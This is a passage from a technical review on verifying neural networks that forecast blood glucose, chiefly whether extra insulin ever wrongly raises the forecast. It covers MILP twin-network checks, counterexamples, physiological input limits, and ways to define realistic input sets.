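For the toy network, this is enough to find the answer by hand:

1. Extra insulin of up to 0.1 lowers the first neuron's input, g − v, by the same amount. Its output h₁ therefore changes by between −0.1 and 0.
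2. The extra insulin raises the second neuron's input, v − g + 1, by the same amount. Its output h₂ therefore changes by between 0 and +0.1.
3. Since F = h₁ + 2h₂, the forecast changes by between −0.1 and +0.2.

Both ends are exact, and the calculation needs no binary variables.

Deeper networks are harder to verify because each layer mixes the rises and falls from the previous one, so the difference entering a neuron can have either sign. Suppose this difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When it is zero, the neuron's two outputs must be equal, but the tightest pair of straight lines that encloses every possible case allows them to differ by up to 0.05 in either direction. These errors accumulate over the layers, although they are much smaller than the errors from relaxing each copy of the network separately.

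*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) compared the two approaches on its own toy network, in which both inputs could change by up to 0.1. The true change in the output was at most 0.2 in either direction. Relaxing the two copies of the network separately gave a range of −2.85 to 1.5. Adding variables for the difference between the copies at each hidden neuron narrowed the range to ±0.275.

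They also timed the exact MILP on small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. It took 0.8 seconds for 16 hidden neurons and 74 seconds for 32, and did not finish within 24 hours for 64. Their approximate method took 1, 5 and 50 seconds for these sizes. On the networks small enough to solve exactly, its bounds were about 13% to 40% too high. Running times also depend on the input set, so these timings are only a rough guide to the glucose networks, but they suggest that an exact check is easily feasible with 16 hidden neurons.

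An approximate method can tighten its bounds by splitting the problem, as in ordinary branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the difference between the copies instead of on a single copy's neuron. One branch assumes the difference entering a neuron is zero or more, and the other assumes zero or less. In each branch, straight lines can describe the possible output differences without the extra slack.

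The method was tested on 817 problems of determining whether small changes to the inputs could move a network's output too far. Tracking the differences without splitting settled 115 of them. Splitting on the differences settled another 204, while two versions that split on individual neurons settled another 93 and 98. The advantage was largest on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where splitting on the differences settled an additional 67 problems and the other two versions settled an additional 12 and 9.

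The new method did worse than the others on one set of image classifiers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where it settled 23 extra problems and they settled 28 and 31. It did worst there when the permitted changes were smallest. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this partly to the many unstable neurons in that classifier, because of which each split had only a small effect.

Most of these problems let every input change, but the insulin check changes only one of fourteen. Fukuda and colleagues also ran a test on 45 problems in which only an eighth of the inputs could change. All three splitting methods settled 39 to 41 of them, although splitting on differences needed about half as many subproblems. For a check on a single insulin dose, the splitting method may therefore affect the running time more than the result. More than half of the 817 problems stayed unsettled, so checks on pairs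 of inputs are still difficult for larger networks.

### Three networks with the same accuracy

The 2020 study grew out of an extended abstract, *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019). For the full study, Kushner and colleagues trained three networks on glucose and insulin records from the observation period of a clinical trial, averaging about 38 days per person. All three have the same fourteen inputs and 60-minute horizon as the basic network described earlier.

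M1 is that basic network, in which every input reaches every neuron of the first layer. M2 splits the first hidden layer into two groups, one receiving only glucose and the other only insulin, and the second hidden layer combines them. Dutta and colleagues introduced this layout in 2018. It imitates physiological models, which combine recent doses into an estimate of the insulin still active in the body. M3 adds sign constraints to the weights in M2's layout to prevent extra insulin from raising the forecast.

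| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| M1, plain | 46 | 63% |
| M2, split first layer | 47 | 62% |
| M3, split with sign constraints | 46 | 61% |
| Repeating the last reading | 56 | 58% |

This table alone gives a developer little reason to prefer one of the three networks over the others. All three beat the naive rule, though by only three to five percentage points on the second measure. The sign constraints barely reduced M3's accuracy.

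### The physiological limits

Without limits, a solver could choose a glucose reading of −1,000 mg/dL or a dose of a million units. Kushner and colleagues defined the input set with four physiological limits:

- Every glucose reading lies between 40 and 400 mg/dL, the range of the sensor.
- Glucose changes by at most 25 mg/dL between neighbouring readings, which are five minutes apart.
- The insulin dose under test lies between 0 and 5 units.
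- Each of the other six doses lies between 0 and 0.1 units.

All four constraints fit directly into a MILP. The second, |Gᵢ − Gᵢ₊₁| ≤ 25, becomes two linear constraints, Gᵢ − Gᵢ₊₁ ≤ 25 and Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ ≤ 25. The 25 comes from a clinical rule of thumb that glucose changes by at most 5 mg/dL per minute. The 5-unit ceiling keeps the tested dose within the range of the training data, where the largest dose was 5.17 units.

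The limit on the rate of change is much stronger than the limit on the range. After any given reading, it leaves a window of at most 50 mg/dL for the next one, out of the 360 that the range allows. Over six steps, this excludes more than 99.999% of the combinations that the range alone would allow. But the rate limit applies to each step separately, so glucose can fall by 25 mg/dL in one step and rise by 25 in the next.

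The fourth limit is based on the judgement that patients rarely take two large doses within half an hour. It excludes cases where someone splits a meal bolus into two doses ten minutes apart, so passing the check would not prove anything about the network's forecasts in those cases.

The researchers tested the seven insulin inputs one at a time. For each, they varied the dose across its range in 0.1-unit steps and computed the largest rise and the largest fall in the forecast. The largest rise shows whether the network breaks the rule, and the largest fall shows how strongly it can respond in the correct direction.

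### Two networks fail and one passes

M1 and M2 both broke the rule. The largest violation was in M2, where 0.1 units more insulin 15 minutes before the latest reading could raise the forecast by about 25 mg/dL, more than half of the network's typical error. M3 passed at all seven inputs. Its constraints already guarantee this result, so the solver's proof mainly confirms that the researchers applied them correctly.

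Kushner and colleagues also express M2's worst result as 250 mg/dL per unit. This is a slope over a very short distance. A whole extra unit would not necessarily raise the forecast by 250 mg/dL, because the slope changes each time a neuron switches on or off along the way.

M2 failed even though its layout was meant to resemble physiology. Keeping insulin separate in the first layer gives a network a natural place to estimate active insulin, but the layout doesn't determine whether that estimate raises or lowers the forecast. The network learns that from the training data. The results don't show that the split made things worse, because the study reports only one trained network of each design, and another M1 or M2 with different random starting weights might have had a larger or smaller violation.

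M3 also responded less strongly to insulin than the other two networks. δ-monotonicity does not test for this difference because it concerns only the sign of the response.

The worst violation involves the dose that the pump delivered 15 minutes before the forecast. A controller cannot change that dose, so it would not encounter this error when comparing doses for the current forecast. But it would encounter the error when planning ahead, because a dose given now becomes the 15-minute-old dose in the forecast made 15 minutes later.

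### A counterexample at the edge of the limits

The solver's output includes concrete inputs, and Kushner and colleagues print one pair for M2. The two copies receive the same glucose history and differ in a single dose:

| Minutes before the latest reading | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 176 | 151 | 176 | 151 | 127 | 102 | 77 | |
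| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 287 |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 313 |

The forecast rises by 26 mg/dL. The dose appears to rise by 0.11 units, slightly more than the permitted 0.1, probably because the printed values are rounded.

The glucose history changes by −25, +25, −25, −24, −25 and −25 mg/dL, so every step is at the limit of 25 or within rounding distance of it. Solvers that search for the worst case tend to return extreme inputs like these. As long as no neuron switches in either copy, the difference z is a linear function of the inputs, and a linear function on a region with flat sides always reaches its maximum at a corner, where inputs hit their limits or neurons switch. The size of the worst case can therefore depend heavily on where the researchers set the limits.

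Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that this example is unrealistic because patients' glucose seldom follows such a pattern. They also would not expect a patient with glucose near the top of the normal range to go without insulin.

The forecast itself is another warning sign. Glucose has just fallen from 176 to 77 mg/dL in 20 minutes, yet M2 predicts 287 in an hour, even without the extra insulin. The input is probably far from M2's training data. The wrong level may also be more dangerous here than the wrong sign. A forecast of 287 would encourage a controller to give insulin to someone close to hypoglycaemia, while the wrong sign would discourage it, because more insulin raises the forecast further.

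The counterexample is still valid, because the property had to hold for every input in the set and this input is in the set. But a developer could reasonably object that no patient will ever produce it, so the researchers repeated the check with glucose histories recorded from patients and got nearly the same bounds.

### Why larger boluses made no difference

Changing the 5-unit dose ceiling did not change the results, even though large doses are the dangerous ones. The researchers tried ceilings from 1 to 10 units, and 10 units is well above the largest dose in the training data.

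This is partly because the counterexample's larger dose is only 0.2 units, so lowering the ceiling to 1 unit does not exclude it. Raising the ceiling to 10 units adds new inputs, but the maximum stays the same, so none of them produces a larger violation. The worst errors of M1 and M2 therefore do not come from extrapolating to huge doses.

These errors occur at doses that a pump could deliver at any time of day, so a rule that blocks unusually large boluses would not prevent a controller from encountering them.

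### Which patients did the data come from?

The 2020 study describes its participants inconsistently, first as a cohort of 24 people and then as 29 adults and adolescents aged 11 to 57. Its data came from a trial that Breton, Patek and colleagues reported in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Insulin Informed Advisory System* (2018), and the trial's abstract gives 24 participants. *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Kushner and colleagues, uses data from the same trial and also gives 24 participants, aged 21 to 62.

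The larger group cannot be the 24 people plus five others, because the smaller group includes someone aged 62 and the larger one has nobody over 57. But both papers give the same average record length, 37.8 days with a standard deviation of 14. The most likely explanation is that the descriptions of two datasets were mixed up in the 2020 study, and 24 is the better-supported number.

The reported errors for the naive rule are also hard to reconcile. Repeating the last reading gives an RMSE of 56 mg/dL at 60 minutes in the 2020 study, but Kushner and colleagues report an average of 37 per person in *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction*. Participants' errors varied so little that pooling them instead of averaging them would raise the 37 by only about 1. Removing meals should have made the naive rule more accurate, since Kushner and colleagues found an error of 34 when people had eaten no carbohydrate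 in the past hour and 45 when they had.

The glucose levels also differ. The training data in the 2020 study have a mean of 191 mg/dL, and their most common value is 400, the sensor's maximum reading. The trial's abstract reports an average of 155 mg/dL in both conditions it compares. The trial's averages may cover a different part of the trial from the observation period, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the networks seem to have learned from records with unusually high and variable glucose.

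These discrepancies make it harder to judge how typical the networks are, but they do not affect the proofs and counterexamples, which hold for the trained networks regardless of where the data came from.

### Do meals explain the errors?

The meal explanation that Kushner and colleagues give for the wrong sign is hard to reconcile with their filter, which dropped stretches of data with a logged meal before the forecast time. If the logs were complete, the filter would have removed most cases in which a bolus came just before a meal, and the networks should have had little chance to learn the pattern.

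However, the filter missed unlogged meals and kept food eaten during the half hour of inputs, which may matter. In *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction*, Kushner and colleagues found that a network without meal inputs had an RMSE of 31 mg/dL when people had eaten carbohydrate in the past hour and 24 mg/dL when they had not. Adding the amount of carbohydrate as an input reduced the 31 to 27. A network without meal data therefore misses some of the effect of recent meals. M2's worst violation is also consistent with this, since a person who took a bolus 15 minutes before the latest reading and started eating soon afterwards would have passed the filter.

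The meal explanation could hold even though meal boluses are usually larger than 1 unit and the printed violation occurs between 0.09 and 0.2 units. A network could respond to any dose above the basal range as if a meal had started. Its forecast would then rise steeply just above 0.1 units and level off at larger doses, so the slope would be steepest where the solver found the violation.

A simpler possibility is that the networks had almost no training data in this range. Because 98% of the insulin values are below 0.1 units, the slope just above that level has little effect on the training error and could be positive or negative by chance. The odd glucose history and the implausible forecast of 287 mg/dL fit this explanation.

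The 2020 study does not test these explanations against each other. One could do so by training M2 many times from different random starting weights and verifying each version. If the violation kept returning at the same dose, the cause would probably be a pattern in the data, whereas chance would be more likely if it moved or changed sign. Another test would use recorded glucose histories, which don't have the zigzags and are much closer to the inputs the network was trained on.

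## What changes when glucose histories come from patient records?

The zigzag glucose history on which M2 failed is unlikely to occur in any patient, so Kushner and colleagues ran an observed-history check. They fixed the glucose readings to a history recorded from a trial participant, let the insulin values vary, and repeated this for 10,800 histories. M1 and M2 failed again, and their largest violations were almost the same size as before.

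This result shows that the two networks make the error on real glucose histories, not only on impossible ones. It gives much less information about how often the error occurs, because it describes only the worst case among the 10,800 histories, with doses that the solver picked.

### Fixed glucose, free insulin

The researchers kept the twin encoding and the limits on insulin, but replaced the limits on glucose range and rate of change with seven equations, each setting one reading to its recorded value. For each insulin input, they solved a separate MILP for every history and used the most extreme result as the bound. Testing all seven insulin inputs required 75,600 searches per network for the largest rise and another 75,600 for the largest fall.

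Each of these problems is smaller than the original. The solver searches over eight numbers (the seven doses and the size of the step) instead of fifteen. In M2 and M3, some first-layer neurons receive only glucose, so their outputs are constant and they need no binary variables.

The histories came from both the training and the test data, which does no harm because the check concerns the networks' responses, not their accuracy. They are a small fraction of the histories the trial could have supplied. Twenty-four people with about 38 days of data each produce about 260,000 readings, and nearly every one could start a seven-value history. Gaps in the records and the filter for meals must account for part of the difference, but the researchers do not explain the rest. The number of histories matters because adding more can raise the maximum but never lower it.

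### A violation from a recorded history

The researchers print one of M2's violations from this check. As before, the two copies of the network differ only in the dose given 15 minutes before the latest reading:

| Minutes before the latest reading | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
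| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

An extra 0.1 units of insulin raises the forecast by 26.3 mg/dL. The glucose history is almost flat for the first 25 minutes, unlike the solver's zigzag.

In the last step, however, glucose drops from 72 to 43 mg/dL in five minutes, a fall of 29 that exceeds the 25 mg/dL limit the researchers had set on physiological grounds. The sensor may have misread, or the clinical rule of thumb behind the limit may be too strict. Either way, a controller connected to that sensor would have passed the reading to its forecasting model. A network could pass the check under physiological limits and still have no guarantee for this patient at this moment, because the input set excludes this history.

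As in the first counterexample, the forecast is also suspiciously high for someone whose glucose has just fallen so low.

The glucose readings in this input come from a patient, but the solver chose all seven insulin doses. It set four of the six doses not under test to their ceiling of 0.1 units, nearly five times the median recorded dose of 0.0208. The tested dose, 0.21 units, is more than a basal dose, though Kushner and colleagues consider the example viable in practice because the readings are real and the dose is small, as one would expect at low glucose. Since 98% of the recorded insulin values are below 0.1 units, at most about 14% of seven-dose windows (seven times 2%) can contain a larger one, assuming that the histories are a fair sample of the records. So for most of the 10,800 histories, any tested dose above the basal range is one that the patient did not take.

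Leaving the insulin free makes sense because a controller compares doses that the patient has not yet received, and we would learn little about that comparison from a check restricted to recorded doses. However, nobody knows whether this sequence of doses would ever occur with the recorded glucose history.

### Why the two bounds can agree

The maximum over a subset of the original inputs cannot exceed the original maximum, because the input that gives the subset its maximum is also in the original set.

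The recorded histories all meet the earlier limit on range, because the sensor reports only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and the limits on insulin are the same in both checks. But at least one history, with a drop from 72 to 43 mg/dL, breaks the limit on the rate of change. The recorded histories are therefore not a subset of the earlier input set, and the observed-history check could in principle have found a larger violation than the first check. The printed examples, with rises of 26 and 26.3 mg/dL, are too close after rounding to show whether it did. If the researchers had removed every history with a step above 25 mg/dL, the rest would have formed a subset, and its bound could have been no higher than the first check's.

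Replacing an enormous range of glucose histories with 10,800 real ones barely changed the worst case. The structure of a ReLU network probably explains this, although Kushner and colleagues did not test that explanation. The forecast's slope depends on which neurons are active, not on the glucose readings themselves. Two very different histories therefore give exactly the same violation if both lead to the same pattern of active neurons. The solver can also vary the insulin, so it may be able to reach a pattern with a steep slope from many histories.

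This should be especially easy in M2. Its first-layer insulin neurons receive no glucose, so the solver can put them into any pattern the permitted doses allow, whatever the glucose history. Glucose affects the slope only through the eight second-layer neurons. The two printed counterexamples fit this account. If both use a step of 0.1 units, their slopes are about 260 and 263 mg/dL per unit, as expected if they share a pattern. Different patterns could also produce similar slopes, but listing the active neurons in each counterexample would show whether the patterns match.

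The matching bounds show only that at least one recorded glucose history allows a violation of nearly the full size. Kushner and colleagues conclude from them that the violations were not edge cases, but a single history that reaches the steepest pattern is enough to bring the bound back to its original level, even if the other 10,799 produce no violation. Because Kushner and colleagues solved a separate problem for each history, they could have answered the broader question by reporting how many histories had a violation, or the largest violation for each.

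### Three histories for the toy network

The toy network from the earlier sections shows how the bounds can also come apart. Suppose that the patient records contain just three glucose readings: 120, 180 and 250 mg/dL. The largest change in the forecast after a full step of 0.1 units then depends on what the solver may choose:

| Glucose | Insulin before the step | Largest change in the forecast |
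|---|---|---|
| anything from 40 to 400 mg/dL | free | +20 mg/dL |
| 120, 180 or 250 mg/dL | free | +10 mg/dL |
| 120, 180 or 250 mg/dL | 0.05 units | −10 mg/dL |

The rise of 20 mg/dL occurs only in the network's steepest pattern, where only the second neuron is active. This pattern occurs when the insulin value v is at least as large as the glucose value g, measured in hundreds of mg/dL. Since v cannot exceed 1, glucose must be 100 mg/dL or lower, but all three readings are higher. No permitted dose can therefore produce the steepest pattern from these records, and the worst violation is half as large as before.

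The three readings also differ from each other:

- At 120 mg/dL, extra insulin raises the forecast if the starting dose is above 0.15 units.
- At 180 mg/dL, it does so only if the starting dose is above 0.75 units.
- At 250 mg/dL, no permitted dose produces a violation.

The maximum of +10 mg/dL hides these differences, just as the bound over 10,800 histories does.

In the last row, the insulin also comes from the records. If each patient had received 0.05 units, an extra 0.1 units lowers all three forecasts by 10 mg/dL, and the network looks correct. But if the patient at 120 mg/dL had received 0.3 units, the extra insulin would wrongly raise the forecast. Whether a check on records finds an error can therefore depend more on how it handles insulin than on how many glucose histories it includes.

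### Inside the domain of validity

A network's domain of validity is the region of inputs in which it can be expected to work. Kushner and colleagues use a common approximation, the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For a single variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. In the training data, that range was 40 to 400 mg/dL for glucose and 0 to 5.17 units for insulin.

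An input can lie inside the hull and still be far from most of the data, as a dose of 0.5 units is.

Checking each variable separately also allows strange combinations. Every reading in the first counterexample is between 40 and 400 mg/dL and passes the range check, but the sequence is odd. The hull of complete histories would be stricter. One measure of the dip at the start of a history is G₃₀ − 2G₂₅ + G₂₀, where the subscripts are minutes before the latest reading. For the first counterexample, this is 176 − 302 + 176 = 50. Every history in the hull is a weighted average of training histories, so its dip can't exceed the largest dip in the training data. If every training history has a dip below 50, the counterexample lies outside the hull.

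The researchers examined how the networks' sensitivity varies within and beyond the separate insulin and glucose ranges. Going beyond the insulin range, to a ceiling of 10 units, did not change the results, but varying glucose within its range changed them greatly.

### Violations by glucose range

For this test, Kushner and colleagues returned to free glucose histories but kept all seven readings within one clinical range. They also lowered the largest permitted change between readings from 25 to 15 mg/dL, which they consider closer to what sensors typically record. They left out readings above 300 mg/dL because they associate such high levels with ketoacidosis, a medical emergency.

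| Range tested (mg/dL) | Share of training glucose values | Violations in M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 40–70 | 6% | larger than in the high range |
| Normal, 70–180 | 44% | larger than in the high range |
| High, 180–300 | 32% | smallest |

Another 16% of the glucose values were above 300 mg/dL, so 48% were above the normal range in total.

The study describes the violations at low and normal glucose as becoming "much larger", which can only mean larger than at high glucose. All three input sets are subsets of the original one, with a narrower range, a stricter limit on change and the same insulin, so none can produce a larger violation than the original check did.

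This ordering is a problem for dosing. M1 and M2 made smaller errors at high glucose, where there is more time to correct a mistake. But a controller most needs the right response when glucose is low or falling toward that range, because it cannot remove insulin once delivered.

The tighter limit on change hardly affected M1's sensitivities, but it reduced M2's largest violation from 25 mg/dL to roughly 10. M2's worst errors therefore seem to need a jump between neighbouring readings. Both printed counterexamples contain one, with steps of 25 mg/dL in the zigzag and a final drop of 29 in the recorded history. The range tests do not prove this, because they exclude histories that cross from one range into another, as the recorded one does when it falls below 70.

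If the pattern holds, M2's full-sized violation in the observed-history check comes from the minority of histories with an unusually steep step, which would make it closer to an edge case than Kushner and colleagues suggest. The remaining error is still serious, because a rise of 10 mg/dL for 0.1 units is a slope of 100 mg/dL per unit in the wrong direction, and the solver found it with glucose changing at an ordinary pace.

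### How often do networks get the direction wrong?

*PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) measured the frequency that the 2020 study did not determine, though on different networks. It used records from 25 people whose pumps adjust insulin automatically. Each person contributed six to eight weeks of data, and the last fifth of each recording period was the test set. The networks received three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data, and running estimates of how much insulin and food was still active in the body. They forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead.

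The researchers took every test window in which current glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added a correction bolus of up to 2 units at the time of the forecast, and left the rest of the record alone. A window passed if the forecast fell or stayed the same. They compared four ordinary networks with their own, PMB-NN, which they had trained to agree with a simple physiological model. The table gives the typical share of windows that passed with 2 extra units, and the typical error at 60 minutes for the period with basal insulin records:

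| Network | Mean absolute error at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | Share of windows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PMB-NN | 25.0 | 85% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 23.7 | 71% |
| Transformer | 24.3 | 41% |
| GRU | 23.0 | 11% |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 1% |

The errors differ by only 2 mg/dL, but the pass rates differ by 84 percentage points. The GRU had the lowest error in this column, yet in a typical case it forecast higher glucose after a correction bolus in 89% of windows. On real patient records, both this network and the LSTM usually responded in the wrong direction. This is much stronger evidence against the edge-case defence than two matching bounds, although it comes from larger networks with longer histories and doesn't show how often M1 and M2 fail.

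The same networks responded well to added carbohydrate. When Zhang and colleagues added it at glucose levels of 80 mg/dL or below, every network's forecast rose or stayed the same in nearly every window. One would expect this contrast from networks that copy the rise in glucose after meals and the boluses taken with them.

These pass rates may make the networks look better than they are, because an unchanged forecast counts as a pass. *Interventional Flow Matching* warns that a model trained on such data can fit it well while ignoring the treatment inputs, and such a model would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the response. After 2 extra units of insulin, PMB-NN's 60-minute forecast fell by a median of 3.9 mg/dL, a small drop for that dose even allowing for insulin's slow start.

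The result also depends on how the tester adds the insulin. PMB-NN passed in 85% of windows in the bolus test but in 57% when the researchers raised only the estimate of active insulin by 2 units, without entering a new bolus. In the second test, its median forecast fell by just 0.36 mg/dL.

Zhang and colleagues test a few chosen doses with the insulin history as recorded and report how often the response goes in the wrong direction, but a dose they did not try could produce a worse response. In the observed-history check, the MILP covers every permitted dose for each history, but Kushner and colleagues report only the largest violation, not how often violations occur. Running the MILP on each history and publishing the full distribution of results would show both the frequency and the worst case.

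The 2026 results also have limits. The participants were mostly older, with a median age of 65, and all used the same combination of pump and sensor. Each network was trained from a single random starting point, so some of the gap between networks, such as the GRU and the transformer, could be due to chance.

### Do correction boluses explain the pattern?

Kushner and colleagues offer two reasons why the violations were smallest at high glucose. First, the training data contain more high readings than normal or low ones. Second, insulin given at high glucose is often a correction bolus, taken without a meal, so the training data include examples in which glucose falls after insulin, as expected.

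The first reason, scarce data, does not fit the paper's numbers. The high range tested, 180 to 300 mg/dL, has 32% of the readings and smaller violations than the normal range, which has 44%. Scarcity could still contribute to the errors at low glucose, which has only 6% of the readings. The size of the input sets doesn't explain the ordering either, because the high range has the smallest violations even though it is the widest of the three and gives the solver the most room to find a bad case.

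The second reason is more plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they acknowledge that whatever the correction boluses taught M1 and M2 was not enough, since both still failed at high glucose. The later evidence is mixed:

- The forecasters that Namazi and Shakeri tested did far better on boluses than on basal changes, as one would expect if separate doses teach a network more than the steady background does. But the simulated boluses include those for meals, so the comparison does not isolate corrections.
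- The model that Isaac and Patel trained did learn that larger doses eventually lower glucose more, but the isolated corrections in its data did not prevent the initial rise in its forecasts.
- Zhang and colleagues tested correction boluses at high glucose directly, and three of their four ordinary networks got the direction wrong in most windows.

The last result is the strongest evidence against a general version of the explanation, because it comes from the situation in which correction boluses should help. It does not refute the explanation for M1 and M2. Automated pumps add insulin while glucose is still rising, which could outweigh what a network learns from correction boluses. The two studies also measure different things, and a network's violations can be small but frequent or large but rare.

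The question matters in practice because the mix of data is changing. In the cohort that Isaac and Patel used, people spent on average 22.7% of the time above 180 mg/dL and 3.1% below 70, compared with 48% and 6% of readings in the 2020 training data. If networks do learn the right sign from corrections at high glucose, records from patients with better control give them fewer examples. These records also contain fewer low readings, so a network trained on them has even less to learn from in the range where a wrong response to insulin is most dangerous.

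## How else can realistic inputs be described to a verifier?

Physiological limits allow glucose histories that no patient would produce, while checking only recorded histories misses real ones that the sensors didn't record. Between these two, a verifier can check weighted averages of records, small regions around records, inputs that are likely under a learned model, or inputs that activate the same neurons as the training data. Each of these sets includes some unrealistic inputs and leaves out some real ones. Researchers have tested them mainly on images, and none of the studies described here used medical time series, so we can judge their likely value for glucose networks only from how they work.

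Flaws in an input set matter because solvers search for extremes. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimisation can systematically exploit small errors in a learned model. This is useful in verification when the error is in the network, but a solver exploits an error in the input set just as readily and then returns a counterexample that no patient would produce.

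### Weighted averages of records

The convex hull of the data is the easiest of these sets to add to a MILP. For records r₁ to r_N, an input x lies in the hull if there are weights λ₁ to λ_N such that:

- x = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_N r_N
- λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1
- every λᵢ ≥ 0

The solver chooses the weights together with the input. The constraints are linear and the weights are continuous, so the hull needs no extra binary variables, but it needs one weight per record. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of weights by starting with a few records and adding others only while they improve the solution.

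A weighted average meets every linear limit that all the records meet. If no recorded glucose reading differs from the next by more than 30 mg/dL, the same is true of every history in the hull. Other regularities can disappear, as two invented records show:

| Minutes before the latest reading | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, glucose (mg/dL) | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
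| Patient A, insulin (units) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient B, glucose (mg/dL) | 180 | 170 | 160 | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 |
| Patient B, insulin (units) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average, glucose (mg/dL) | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Average, insulin (units) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Averaging a rising and a falling history gives a flat one with two boluses 20 minutes apart. Flat glucose and a dose of 2 units are both ordinary, but this combination may never occur. Kushner and colleagues set their physiological limits to exclude second large doses, but the hull allows them.

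*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) describes the general problem that a convex hull does not capture holes in the data, gaps between clusters or boundaries that curve inwards.

The hull can also leave out real inputs. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) notes that a considerable portion of the test images in standard datasets lie outside the hull of the training images. The problem grows with the number of values in each input, and above about 100 values, new data almost never fall inside the hull. The networks in the 2020 glucose study take only 14 values, but a network that uses three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data at five-minute intervals takes 108.

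Maragno and colleagues tested the hull by having a solver find the cheapest food-aid basket that people would still like. A neural network trained on simulated data predicted each basket's palatability on a scale from 0 to 1. Its typical error was about 0.03 on ordinary baskets but 0.23 on the baskets the solver chose, because the solver moved to regions where the network was wrong. Restricting the solver to the hull brought the error back to 0.03 and raised the average solving time from 15 to 28 seconds.

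*Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) found the same effect in engine design. When the solver only had to keep each input within its recorded range, the solution drifted to an area with no training data. Constraining the solution to the hull prevented this. Both results show that a hull excludes many inputs on which a network's output means little, but not that every input inside it is realistic.

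*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) adds the outcome to each record before forming the convex hull. An input is then allowed only if it and the network's prediction for it, taken together, are a weighted average of recorded input-outcome pairs. On test problems with known answers, the prediction at the solver's chosen point was usually closer to the truth with this set than with other sets.

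That helps someone who uses a network to make a decision, but a verifier is used to find bad predictions, and this constraint could exclude them. For example, it might rule out M2's forecast of 287 mg/dL for a patient whose glucose had just fallen to 77, because the forecast itself is so unusual.

### Clusters and small regions

Maragno and colleagues also divide the records into clusters and use a separate hull for each. A binary variable for each cluster makes the solver take all its weights from a single cluster. If patients A and B belong to different clusters, the solver can no longer average them. With 50 clusters solved in parallel and a tree-based model in place of the network, the food problem took 89% less time, and the cost of the best basket rose by less than 0.25% on average. Excluding the points between clusters therefore made little difference in that problem, but the same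 may not be true for glucose records.

An isolation forest can also exclude inputs that fall in gaps in the data. It is a collection of random decision trees that isolate unusual points after only a few splits, so a MILP can require an input to pass through many splits in every tree. Zhu and Burer report that in an earlier comparison of six ways to keep a solver near its data, isolation forests were generally the most accurate.

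Another option is to keep each input xⱼ within a radius ρ of its recorded value rⱼ, so that |xⱼ − rⱼ| ≤ ρ for every j. Setting ρ = 0 for glucose and leaving insulin unconstrained gives the observed-history check. A small positive radius would allow for sensor error.

The region would also allow some zigzags. With ρ = 10 mg/dL, one reading can rise by 10 mg/dL while the next falls by 10, so a recorded step can grow by as much as 20 mg/dL. M2's worst errors seem to need large steps, so the region would need a limit on the rate of change too.

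These regions usually leave out too many realistic inputs. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew boxes around images of handwritten digits, using the largest radius from the annual verification competition. The boxes contained none of the test images. Glucose records have fewer values than the hundreds of pixels in a digit image, so boxes around them would probably cover more, but a new patient's record could easily fall outside all of them.

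Larger regions can cover a whole group of records. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a tool called DeepSafe, which groups nearby records with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. They suggest using the verified regions as a safeguard during operation, by checking whether a new input lies inside one. A glucose forecast is a number rather than a label, so a developer would first have to group the records another way, such as by glucose range.

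### Why glucose and insulin are harder to describe together

Seven glucose readings taken five minutes apart are closely related, so a range and a rate limit already exclude most impossible histories. Insulin is mostly given in tiny doses, with an occasional large dose, or bolus, whose timing matters. A bolus can fall at any of seven times and follow many different glucose patterns, so there are few examples of each combination.

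The records also leave out causes. A bolus given while glucose is falling makes sense if the patient is about to eat but otherwise looks like a mistake, and the network's inputs do not include the meal.

The hardest problem is that a sensitivity check concerns doses patients did not receive, while records show only the doses they did. An input set that closely matches the records reflects how patients and pumps usually dose insulin. It may therefore exclude the most dangerous case, extra insulin while glucose is falling, because hardly anyone gives it then. Leaving insulin unconstrained would include this case but also allow doses that make no sense given the glucose history. More data would provide more examples but would not remove this trade-off.

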